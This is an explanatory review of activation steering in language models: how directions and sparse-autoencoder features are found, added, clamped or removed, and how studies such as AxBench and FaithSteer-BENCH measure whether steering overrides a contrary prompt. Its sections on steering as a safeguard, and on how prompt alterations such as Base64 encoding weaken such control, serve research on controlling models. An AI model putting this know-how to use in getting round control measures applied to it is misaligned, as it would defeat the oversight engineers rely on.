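# When forced internal features conflict with the prompt: does steering override instructions in language models?

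## What does it mean to force an internal feature, and when does that conflict with the prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People normally control it through the prompt, the text they give it. Since about 2023, researchers have also controlled these models by *steering* them. They find the pattern of internal numbers that goes with a concept, such as a bridge or the programming language Python, and strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model runs. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

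A user may ask for one thing while an engineer's internal setting pushes the model towards another. Anyone who hopes to use such settings as a safeguard needs to know whether the prompt or the setting shapes the output. That depends on what the engineer changes, how they change it, and what counts as a conflict. On the last point, much of the popular evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

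A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. In the standard description, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out, each layer does two things to a token's list. An attention component brings in information from the earlier tokens, and a second component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token by itself. Both add their result to the list instead of replacing it:

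after attention: h̃ = h + Attention(h and the lists of earlier tokens)

after the MLP: next h = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

The list is therefore a running total, which researchers call the *residual stream*. With layers numbered from 0, the stream at the input of layer l is the sum of 2l + 1 contributions, one from the initial conversion of the token and two from each earlier layer (*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, 2026). After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

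An *activation*, written h, is the list of numbers the model computes for a token at a given layer. The prompt affects the output only through activations, and steering edits those same activations, so the two can conflict. An edit at a middle layer isn't necessarily final, because later layers keep adding to the activations.

### Finding a direction

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a *direction* in activation space. Moving the activation along that direction makes the concept more or less present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) pairs this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, pushing the activation hard along one also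 moves it a little along many others.

The cheapest way to find a direction is the *difference in means*. The researcher collects prompts that contain the concept and prompts that don't, runs the model on both sets, averages the activations at one layer and subtracts:

v = mean activation on prompts with the concept − mean activation on prompts without it

Averaging cancels out variation among individual prompts and leaves the difference between the two sets. If the prompts with the concept are also longer, v reflects length too, so the sets have to match in everything except the concept.

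Arditi and colleagues studied the refusal of requests, using 128 prompts per side. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and for several token positions at the end of the prompt, then kept the one that worked best on another 32 prompts per side. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) applied the same method to pairs of programming languages and software libraries, such as Python and C++. They averaged over the last few tokens of each prompt and chose the layer by testing every one on half of their prompts. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes an earlier version of the technique that took the difference between just two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Averaging over many examples gave more robust vectors.

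### Finding labelled features with a sparse autoencoder

With difference in means, somebody has to think of the concept first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active items out of a very large stock. Its first half computes a strength for every item i in the stock:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. The second half tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ:

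h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the items used, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few items. An item with a human-readable label is called a *feature*.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released in March 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, so the features may miss a lot. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

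People or other models label each feature last, after reading the texts on which it is most active. For one feature in the largest SAE, the strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs, with weaker responses to other landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after its strongest activations, because most of the time that this one is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that the label fits the text less well as the activation weakens. This objection matters less for steering than for detecting mentions of the bridge, since steering strongly toward a feature uses high activations, where the label fits best. But strong steering usually pushes the feature well past its highest natural value, and nobody has checked the label in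 that range except by looking at what the steered model writes.

### Three ways to force it

The simplest intervention is adding:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the *steering strength*. Rahman and colleagues add the vector at one layer, to every token.

*Clamping* fixes a feature at a chosen value c whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's rebuilt version and the leftover error, overwrite one feature's strength in the rebuilt version, and put the error back untouched. Everything except that one feature cancels, so the operation comes to

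h′ = h + (c − f(h))d

They apply it at every token position and measure c in multiples of the feature's maximum over the SAE's training data. Interesting effects usually required values outside the feature's natural range, and they mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. They suspect out-of-range values are needed because related features normally fire together, while clamping changes only one of them. At around 100 times the maximum, the output typically became incoherent, for example repeating one token endlessly.

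An engineer can do the same with a plain direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses h′ = h + (T − v·h)v, where v has length one, v·h is how far the activation already extends along v, and T is the target. Setting T to zero gives the last of the three interventions, removal by projection:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

If the vector r doesn't have unit length, the formula for removing its direction becomes h′ = h − (h·r / ‖r‖²)r. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) lists adding and removing a direction as the two popular methods. Arditi and colleagues add the direction at a single layer but remove it at every layer and position, which keeps later layers from writing it back in.

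A toy example shows how the three differ. Suppose activations have only two numbers and v is (1, 0), so the first number measures the concept. One prompt produces (3, 1), with the concept present, and another produces (−5, 1), strongly against it.

| Intervention | Start: (3, 1) | Start: (−5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, α = 4 | (7, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Fixing at T = 10 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Removing | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

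Adding keeps the gap of 8 that the two prompts created, while fixing and removing erase it at that layer. *How Language Models Choose Sides* compared adding and fixing on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using prompts with conflicting instructions, such as JSON against plain text. The two methods behaved almost identically at matched strength, with the steering score peaking at 0.530 for adding and reaching 0.522 for fixing. The main benefit of fixing was more coherent text at extreme strengths. The comparison covered only one model and four kinds of conflict. Fixing one direction leaves all the others free, and the prompt keeps acting through those, which may explain why fixing did not withstand contrary prompts much better than adding.

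Prompting, by contrast, changes only the input text, and the model computes its activations as usual. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, so its effect persists across all later prompts. Steering leaves both the text and the weights unchanged, and its effect ends when the engineer turns it off.

### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known demonstration, in May 2024, Anthropic let the public chat for 24 hours with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which engineers had turned up the bridge feature. In its announcement, the company stressed that it had not used a *system prompt* (instructions the developer places before the user's message) or fine-tuning.

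In the experiments behind the demo, Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to 10 times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, when asked "what is your physical form?", the model usually replied that it had none because it was an AI model, but with the feature clamped it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". The announcement doesn't give the strength used in the public version, so the factor of 10 is known only for the experiments.

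The bridge also came up when users hadn't asked about it. According to Anthropic, the model's advice on how to spend $10 was to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and its love story was about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the blogger Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The recipe he got for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog and keeping the bridge open to pedestrians while the chocolate dried.

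Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, knew of no public reproduction of this a year and a half later. He set out to build one with an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and warned that it was "not as easy as one might think".

### Silent prompt, contrary context, contrary instruction

Suppose an engineer has forced the bridge feature on and a user wants a recipe for tomato soup.

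A *silent prompt*, such as "Give me a recipe for tomato soup," neither asks for the steered concept nor excludes it. If the output lists the ingredients and then recommends eating the soup with a view of the Golden Gate, the recommendation is strange and unhelpful, but it breaks no instruction.

Now suppose the system prompt describes the assistant as a village cook in Umbria who has never travelled, and the same request follows three sample recipes that mention no landmarks. A bridge in the soup recipe would clash with the persona and the samples, though the prompt doesn't forbid one. This is *contrary context*, meaning examples, a persona description, a document or an image that points away from the concept without forbidding it.

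Templeton and colleagues report cases in which steering made a model's output contradict its prompt. They clamped a feature that tracks functions that add numbers to 5 times its maximum, then gave the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. Without steering, the model correctly answered 2. With steering, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. They also clamped a feature for coding errors to −5 times its maximum on a program with a misspelled variable name, and the model predicted the result the program would have given without the mistake. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) vary the amount of contrary context by changing the number of worked examples in the prompt, up to 128, and also vary the steering strength.

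Finally, the user might write, "Give me a recipe for tomato soup. Do not mention bridges, San Francisco or any landmark." This is a *contrary instruction*, a prompt that explicitly asks for the opposite of what steering pushes towards. If the output mentions the bridge anyway, and would not have done so without steering, it is an *override*. Engineers can also use steering to keep a concept out, which is called *suppression*. If they force the bridge feature down, a contrary instruction would ask for a soup recipe that mentions the Golden Gate.

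### Why an intruding bridge proves little about instructions

The toll, the love story, the pelican and the pretzels all come from silent prompts, which leave many continuations open, so steering only has to favour some over others. In an example with invented numbers, the bridge appears whenever the total push towards it is above zero, and steering contributes 6. A silent prompt contributes 0, so the bridge appears. An instruction to leave the bridge out contributes −8, so the total is −2 and the bridge does not appear. With the silent prompt, a steering push of 1 would also have made the bridge appear. Its appearance there therefore shows that the steering push is positive, but not how large an opposing push it could overcome.

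A model can have a strong default even when the prompt states no preference. Rahman and colleagues found that their unsteered models strongly favoured Python and the library NumPy when the prompt named neither, so steering towards something else had to override that default. Similarly, the model's usual answer to the question about physical form came from training, and steering replaced it. But overriding a default is different from overriding a request, and Rahman and colleagues tested the two separately. Under neutral prompts, steering often determined the choice almost completely in one of their models, CodeGemma-7B. When the prompts asked for the opposite, steering across their three models was weaker and less consistent towards the rarer libraries, though it often still worked for the common ones.

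At least one user did give Golden Gate Claude a contrary instruction. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, a chat log from 24 May 2024, riceissa (2024) proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten responses. The model's reply accepted the rule, but soon afterwards the model described itself as able to recreate "the iconic San Francisco landmarks". When asked after further rounds where it was located, it produced a seascape with the Golden Gate Bridge rising in the west.

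This may well be an override, but the evidence is a single conversation. The user muddied the rule at one point by asking to play "specifically with" San Francisco and the bridge. The bridge had already come up many times before the game began, and a question about location invites a place name. Most importantly, nobody ran the same messages through unsteered Claude 3 Sonnet. The unsteered model would probably have avoided the bridge, but showing an override requires making this comparison over many prompts and scoring the outputs by a fixed rule.

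## How do researchers measure whether the feature or the prompt won?

To show that steering overrides the prompt, researchers have to run the same instructions that conflict with the steered feature both with and without steering. The model breaks some of these instructions even without steering, and those failures shouldn't count as overrides.

The researcher also needs silent prompts, which don't mention the concept, with and without steering. Suppose a user tells the model not to mention the bridge, and the steered model leaves it out of a soup recipe. Either the instruction overrode the steering, or the steering was too weak to put a bridge in any recipe. Steering the model on a plain request for a soup recipe shows whether the bridge appears when nothing forbids it. Running silent prompts without steering shows whether the model mentions the concept by default, which matters for concepts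 such as Python that turn up on their own.

### Counting overrides

Here are invented results for 100 soup requests that leave the bridge unmentioned and 100 that ban it:

| Recipes that mention the bridge | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 silent prompts | 1 | 90 |
| 100 contrary instructions | 5 | 60 |

The model obeys 95 of the bans without steering and 40 with it, a *net change* of 55 percentage points. Steering puts the bridge into 90 of the recipes requested without a ban but only 60 of those requested with one, so the ban weakens the steering without cancelling it.

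The *override rate* is the share of those 95 obeyed bans that the model breaks under steering. To calculate it, researchers have to compare each prompt's results with and without steering, because the totals alone are consistent with different rates. If all 40 bans the model obeys under steering are among the 95, it broke 55 of them, and the rate is 55/95, or 58%. But if steering also made the model obey the five bans it had ignored before, only 35 of the 40 are among the 95, and the rate is 60/95, or 63%.

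Researchers can compute the net change without pairing results by prompt, as long as both runs use the same prompts, or random samples from the same pool, with the same settings and scoring rule. But the net change subtracts the number of prompts that steering fixed from the number it broke, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

The override rate is based on the assumption that each prompt has one fixed outcome, which is true if the model always picks its most probable next token. But models usually choose tokens partly at random. If the unsteered model obeys each ban with a probability of 95%, then on a second unsteered run it would break about 5% of the bans it obeyed the first time, which would look like a 5% override rate. Researchers can account for this by running each prompt several times or by reporting the rate for a second unsteered run. Random flips don't bias the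 net change, because they cancel out on average.

Both figures also depend on what counts as following the steering. A steered model might break the ban by writing "bridge bridge bridge" instead of a recipe, but few people would call that a successful override. If 10 of the 55 broken bans in the lower case look like this, the override rate drops to 45/95, or 47%.

### Forced choice

The cheapest way to score an outcome is to offer the model two answers and compare their probabilities. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. They used the *logit* of each answer, the raw score that the model converts into a probability:

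m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(answer that doesn't)

The effect of steering on a question is m with steering minus m without it. This difference captures even shifts too small to change the answer.

Steering overrides the prompt only if m crosses zero, so even a large shift may not be enough. Suppose a contrary instruction puts m at −4, which gives the steered answer a probability of about 2% against the instructed one. If steering raises m by 3, to −1, that probability rises to about 27%, and the instructed answer is still more likely.

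Forced-choice tests also score only a single token, so a model that would go on to write nonsense, or retract its answer in the next sentence, gets the same score as one that would continue sensibly. To find out what users would see, researchers need to let the model write a full response.

### Open-ended text and the AxBench score

Free text needs a grader, and researchers usually employ another language model as the judge. The best-known protocol comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. For each of 500 concepts per test set, they sampled ten everyday instructions, let the steered model write up to 128 tokens, and had the judge give three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2:

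- the concept score, for how well the text incorporates the steered concept;
- the instruct score, for how closely the text relates to the instruction;
- the fluency score, for how natural the text is.

Researchers tried asking the judge for a single grade, but it usually did not penalize a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added a fluency score because a steered model could otherwise score well with disconnected fragments on the right topics.

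The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruct + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, and it is 0 if any of them is 0. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Scores of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. This scoring is reasonable when the aim is a helpful answer that also contains the concept.

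This scoring method works badly when the steered feature conflicts with the prompt. For example, a user might ban mentions of bridges, and the steered model might still write a fluent soup recipe full of them. A judge who treats the broken ban as a failure to follow the instruction would give the recipe 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. The combined score would then be 0, the same as for gibberish, even though steering clearly overrode the prompt.

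The actual AxBench judge might score the text the opposite way. Its prompt limits the instruct score to "the degree of relatedness in terms of topic". The recipe is still about soup, so it could get 2, 2 and 2, a perfect result. The same text can therefore score at either end of the scale, depending on the wording of one grading prompt. AxBench's instructions weren't written to oppose the concepts, so Wu and colleagues didn't have to settle this, and their ranking of prompting above steering isn't evidence about which wins in a conflict.

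Researchers also need to check the judges' ratings by hand. In one sample in the paper's appendix, the model was asked to explain natural selection while being steered towards enjoyable experiences. The text describes sunshine, picnics and laughter and never explains natural selection. The printed ratings are 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, which seem reversed. They are identical to the ratings printed under the preceding sample, so this may be a copying error rather than the judge's mistake.

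### Scoring suppression

When steering is meant to suppress a concept, the concept score has to be reversed. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, subtract it from 2, so a text free of the concept scores 2 and a text full of it scores 0. They leave the instruct and fluency scores unchanged and take the harmonic mean as before. They also have another model rewrite the user prompts to call for the concept, so that the prompts conflict with the steering.

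The instruct and suppression scores can now conflict. Suppose the user asks for a tomato soup recipe that mentions the Golden Gate, and steering removes the bridge completely. The suppression score is 2. If the judge compares the recipe with the whole request, it might give 1 for the instruction, since half of what the user wanted is missing, and the total is 1.5. If the bridge instead gets a passing mention, suppression is 1, the judge gives 2 for the instruction, and the total is again 1.5. Complete and partial suppression are very different results for a safety control, but they get the same total here, so the separate scores are more useful.

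A suppression score also rewards text that avoids the concept only because it is off topic. An essay about gardening gets the full 2 because it doesn't mention a bridge, and only the instruct score counts against it.

For some tests, Wu, Yu and colleagues replaced the judge model's concept score with one from a program. They used 20 concepts that a simple rule can check, like "include a telephone number in your response". The judge still scored fluency and instruction following, but the program's score determined whether the steering or the prompt won. This is more trustworthy than relying on a model's opinion, but most concepts that matter for safety can't be reduced to a rule.

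### Picking the strength afterwards

Even a good scoring rule gives misleading results if researchers try many steering strengths and report only the best. For example, suppose a direction has no effect and the concept appears by chance in 10% of outputs. If researchers test 14 strengths on five prompts each, there is about a 70% chance that at least one strength shows the concept in two or more of its five outputs. Reporting only that strength would give a useless direction a success rate of 40% or more. Trying many layers causes the same problem.

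AxBench chooses among 14 steering strengths using five of the ten instructions, then scores the winner on the other five, so the strength isn't tuned on the prompts used for the reported score. However, this procedure favours mild steering, because it picks the strength with the highest overall score, and instruct scores fell steadily as strength rose for every method. That suits a comparison of helpfulness, but it tends to discard the strengths most likely to override a contrary instruction. A study of override has to choose its strength by a rule that fits its own question, using prompts that are left out of the reported results.

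### Damage that looks like control

Strong steering in any direction can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. If the prompt asks for JSON and the steering is towards plain text, a model damaged in this way will also fail to produce JSON. To rule this out, researchers steer equally strongly along random directions and count the non-JSON outputs again.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran a random-direction control on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They suppressed three related features together, which sometimes made the model fill recipes and repair instructions with meaningless codes instead of content. They then pushed the activations along 50 random directions, changing their length and angle by the same amount as the features had. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the features and in 6 of 2,400 with the random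 directions, so this kind of damage came from the particular directions and not just from the size of the push.

The random pushes still reduced the variety of words in the outputs to 0.65 of its normal level, no better than suppressing a single feature. Researchers therefore can't assume that a random direction does nothing, and have to measure how often it makes the model break the same instructions.

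The usual checks for broken text are also too lenient. The same study raised a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", named for phrases in which a model denies having feelings, and asked Qwen questions such as whether it was sentient. At a moderate strength, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 87.5% to 34.4%. A standard detector, which looks for very short outputs and for words or characters repeated many times in a row, flagged none of the 96 answers. A stricter test, which also catches recycled phrases and a narrow vocabulary, passed only 12 of them, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Most of the answers kept returning to phrases about pondering and contemplation, so counting every missing disclaimer as a success would have included a lot of damaged text.

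### When the label is wrong

In that experiment, turning up a feature labelled as disclaimers produced fewer disclaimers. The label described the texts on which the feature was most active, not the effect of turning it up.

The Qwen result is hard to interpret because so much of the text was damaged. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner case in Gemma-2-2B, using a feature labeled as covering disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Turning this feature down cut the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, which fits the label. But it also raised the share using a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, while the text stayed about as varied as before.

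Researchers write the contrary instruction to oppose the feature's label, so a wrong label can make the result misleading. If the feature pushes the model towards something else, the prompt and the steering may hardly conflict, and a model that satisfies both will seem to have followed the prompt over the steering. Testing the feature first, at a range of strengths, on prompts that give no instruction about the labelled behavior would catch this.

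Nobody knows how common the problem is. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other clean case. The paper attributes this to the text already breaking down at the steering strengths where a switch would show. The three models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. For two of them, the researchers steered the chat version using an SAE trained on the base version.

### Averages that hide failures

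Steering can work on average and still push many prompts the wrong way. Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat with difference-in-means vectors, built from 250 examples per behaviour and tested on 500 others. They tried seven kinds of training prompt, and the vectors from every kind shifted m in the intended direction when averaged over the behaviours. But on about a third of the individual questions, m shifted the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

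If two thirds of the questions shift by +2 and one third by −1 (invented numbers), the average shift is +1, but a company relying on the steering as a safeguard would care about the third that got worse.

The figure of one third counts every negative shift, however small, and many of these won't have changed the model's answer. The study covers one older model at a fixed steering strength, and its test questions contained no instructions that conflicted with the steering.

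Researchers can spot unreliable directions in advance by checking whether the activation differences of the individual training pairs point in similar directions. When they did, steering was stronger and pushed the model the wrong way on fewer questions. When the differences were scattered, their average described hardly any of them.

### One fixed setting under stress

An engineer who deploys steering has to choose a strength before seeing the users' prompts. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, built their tests around this constraint. For each model and method, they picked a layer and a strength, using separate questions to choose the strength, and then left both alone. They tested the result on ordinary prompts and on altered ones, all in forced-choice form. A method had to pass three gates:

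- Control: the average probability of the intended answer had to reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15 over the unsteered model, with further limits on accuracy and variance.
- Utility: accuracy on general knowledge and reading tests could fall by at most 0.02.
- Robustness: under the worst alteration, the probability of the intended answer had to stay at 80% or more of its normal value.

Their combined results cover steering towards refusal with two methods, difference in means and ITI (inference-time intervention), on four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. ITI took its direction from a classifier trained to separate the two kinds of activation. All eight combinations of method and model failed the control gate. Difference in means passed the utility gate on every model, while ITI passed it on none. Only difference in means on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

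All eight cases failed the control gate, although steering raised the average probability of the refusing answer in each, by between 0.03 and 0.22. On Llama-2-7B-chat, difference in means raised it from 0.65 to 0.77, which was less than the required gain, and its variance was also over the limit. Ding and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting development data, and slightly more lenient ones would have changed some verdicts. The gate does show that none of these settings gave strong and steady control, even when nothing in the prompt opposed the steering.

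The single pass for robustness, by Gemma-7B, is weak evidence because the model started with a low score. For most settings, the most damaging alteration was encoding the question in Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. All eight combinations then scored between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give. Quite possibly the models couldn't read the question, in which case we learn little about steering from the test. Gemma-7B fell from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83% of its score, and passed. Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 0.77 to 0.51, keeping 66%, and failed.

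Milder changes had mixed effects. Relabelling the options from A and B to 1 and 2 moved the refusal results by at most 0.05 in either direction. A preamble describing the exchange as a steering evaluation raised the difference-in-means result from 0.75 to 0.86 on Llama-2-13B-chat but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.61 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Ding and colleagues ran a stress test that comes close to a contrary instruction. They placed a rule before and after each question, for example that the model must never coordinate with other AI systems and must always side with humans. With difference-in-means steering, adding the rule lowered the probability of the refusing answer from 0.77 to 0.63 on Llama-2-7B-chat and left it at 0.75 on the 13B model. It isn't clear that such a rule opposes refusal, and the results don't include unsteered models under the same rule, so they don't show how much steering contributed.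 For Llama-2-7B-chat, steering added 0.13 if the unsteered model would have scored 0.50 with the rule, but nothing if it would have scored 0.63.

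## How well does steering work when the prompt does not oppose it?

A developer who wants a concept in the output can steer the model towards it, fine-tune the model to produce it, or ask for it in the prompt. If the user's own prompt doesn't mention the concept, prompting usually works best. Steering has closed much of the gap since early 2025, and one steering method from 2026 has slightly outperformed prompting on some tests.

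### The AxBench ranking

Wu and colleagues ran the first AxBench comparison in January 2025 on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from Google. They steered each model at two layers, which gave four test sets of 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features at those layers. For the prompting method, another model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's instruction.

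These are the average scores over the four sets, on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | What it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations of the prompt's tokens, through a small learned transformation | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | The weights, through a small learned addition | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along a direction learned from example responses | 0.543 |
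| Difference in means | Activations, along the difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| SAE | Activations, along a feature's direction | 0.165 |

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation and LoReFT for low-rank representation fine-tuning. AxBench counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it doesn't change the model's own weights. The figure for full fine-tuning covers only the 2B model and 20 concepts per set, because training a whole model for every concept took too much compute.

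The SAE's average score of 0.165 means that at most about one response in six passed all three ratings, since a response that fails any of them gets 0 and every other response gets at least 1. Prompting rose from about 0.7 to about 1.07 with the larger model, while the SAE stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 on every set.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which a language model had written automatically. Such labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. But when the researchers instead used labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, and steered with that feature, the average score fell slightly, to 0.157. A feature that recognises a concept well therefore isn't necessarily good at producing it.

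### Training a direction on its effects

Of the three methods, only ReFT-r1 uses the steered model's output to learn its directions, which probably explains much of its lead over difference in means and SAEs.

Wu, Yu and colleagues took this further in May 2025 with Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). For each concept they collected 72 instructions, each with two responses: an ordinary one, y, and one that works the concept in, yᶜ. With steering on, training should make the model prefer yᶜ. The preference is

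Δ = (β / length of yᶜ) · log p(yᶜ) − (1 / length of y) · log p(y)

where p is the probability the steered model gives to the whole response. Dividing by length stops training from favouring a response just because it is short. Training then adjusts the vector to reduce the loss −log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ).

If β is 1 and the log-probability per token is −2 for the response with the concept and −1 for the ordinary one, then Δ is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If a change to the vector swaps the two values, Δ becomes 1 and the loss drops to 0.31.

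β is often above 1. It grows with the gap between the two responses in the unsteered model, so training pushes hardest on text the model would almost never write, such as a remark about the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

The other half of the objective reverses the preference. The researchers remove the vector's direction from the activations wherever it is present, and train the vector so that the model then prefers the ordinary response. Training therefore produces a single vector that can be added to introduce the concept or removed to suppress it.

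RePS is called "reference-free" because it does not measure each preference relative to the unsteered model, as an earlier method, BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization), did. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this comparison holds the vector too close to normal behaviour, which is a handicap when the desired output is abnormal. On the 9B set for layer 20, a BiPO vector scored 0.217 and a RePS vector 0.892. But a vector trained only to make yᶜ more likely, with no rejected response, scored 0.788, so the preference part helped by much less than the comparison with BiPO suggests.

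The next table compares RePS vectors with prompting and with LoRA and LoReFT, both also trained with RePS:

| Test set | Prompting | Steering vector | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.758 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.759 |
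| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 |

The tests on the two Gemma-3 models used only 100 concepts and allowed much longer responses, so their higher scores don't show that steering improves with size. The ratio of the steering score to the prompting score is more informative. The steering vector reached 82% or 83% of the prompting score on four of the six sets, including both Gemma-3 models. It beat prompting on one 2B set, but reached only 58% of the prompting score on the later layer of the 9B model. Choosing the wrong layer apparently lowers this ratio more than moving to a larger model does, though the two 9B sets also contain different concepts.

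Whether the steering vector beats fine-tuning depends on the model. LoRA and LoReFT beat the vector on both 2B sets, though narrowly in one case, and on the later 9B layer. The vector did clearly better on the other three sets. These results cover only a narrow kind of fine-tuning, which trains small additions to the model on 72 pairs of responses per concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for training settings might raise the LoRA and LoReFT scores. LoReFT's drop to 0.436 on the largest model looks more like a failed training run than a limit of fine-tuning.

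### Can better features rescue the SAE?

Unlike SAEs, which were attractive because they supply a ready-made set of features, RePS needs training examples for each new concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAE features because it relied on poor labels.

They labelled features with posts from Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which each feature was active. A feature matched a tag if it was active often enough on most posts with the tag and on few posts without it. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. Then they clamped each feature in Gemma-2-9B at a range of values.

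With features from several of the forums, steering scored about as well as the LoRA baseline from AxBench, which scored around 0.6 on this model. The paper's title also claims that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but prompting still scored higher than steering. Prompting's score was also higher than before, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to ask for than a wordy automatic label.

The improvement seems to come from the choice of features as well as the labels. When the researchers sampled 100 features at random and used the features' old automatic labels, they roughly reproduced the poor AxBench result. Steering worked better with the features their own procedure had picked, even with the old labels. AxBench had already set a separate strength for every concept, although the researchers present setting one for each feature as a departure from it.

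This helps explain the failed repair in AxBench. The AxBench researchers started from a fixed concept and had to use the best available feature, however bad. Jørgensen and Hansen could search all features and tags and keep only the best matches, so they never had to steer towards a concept with no good feature. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well. But an engineer who needs to control a particular behaviour can't choose the concept that way, so the AxBench test is more relevant to that job. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

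The sample outputs illustrate these scores. With an alcohol feature clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which the judge scored 1.5. With a China feature clamped, a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, produced a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored the request. With an ornithology feature clamped, the model described Walt Disney as a rather plain bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this 0 for the concept, which seems harsh.

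For the Eiffel Tower replication of Golden Gate Claude, the author searched for features by label in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, read the texts that activated each one most, and kept only those that clearly referred to the tower. The main experiment used a single feature at layer 15. The best steering strength was about twice the feature's highest natural activation, compared with ten times in Anthropic's experiments, and the useful range was narrow. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish.

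On 400 new instructions at the best strength, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The combined score averaged only 0.44, lower than any of the three individual averages, because responses that scored well on one measure often scored poorly on another. A system prompt telling the model to mention the tower in every answer scored 1.67.

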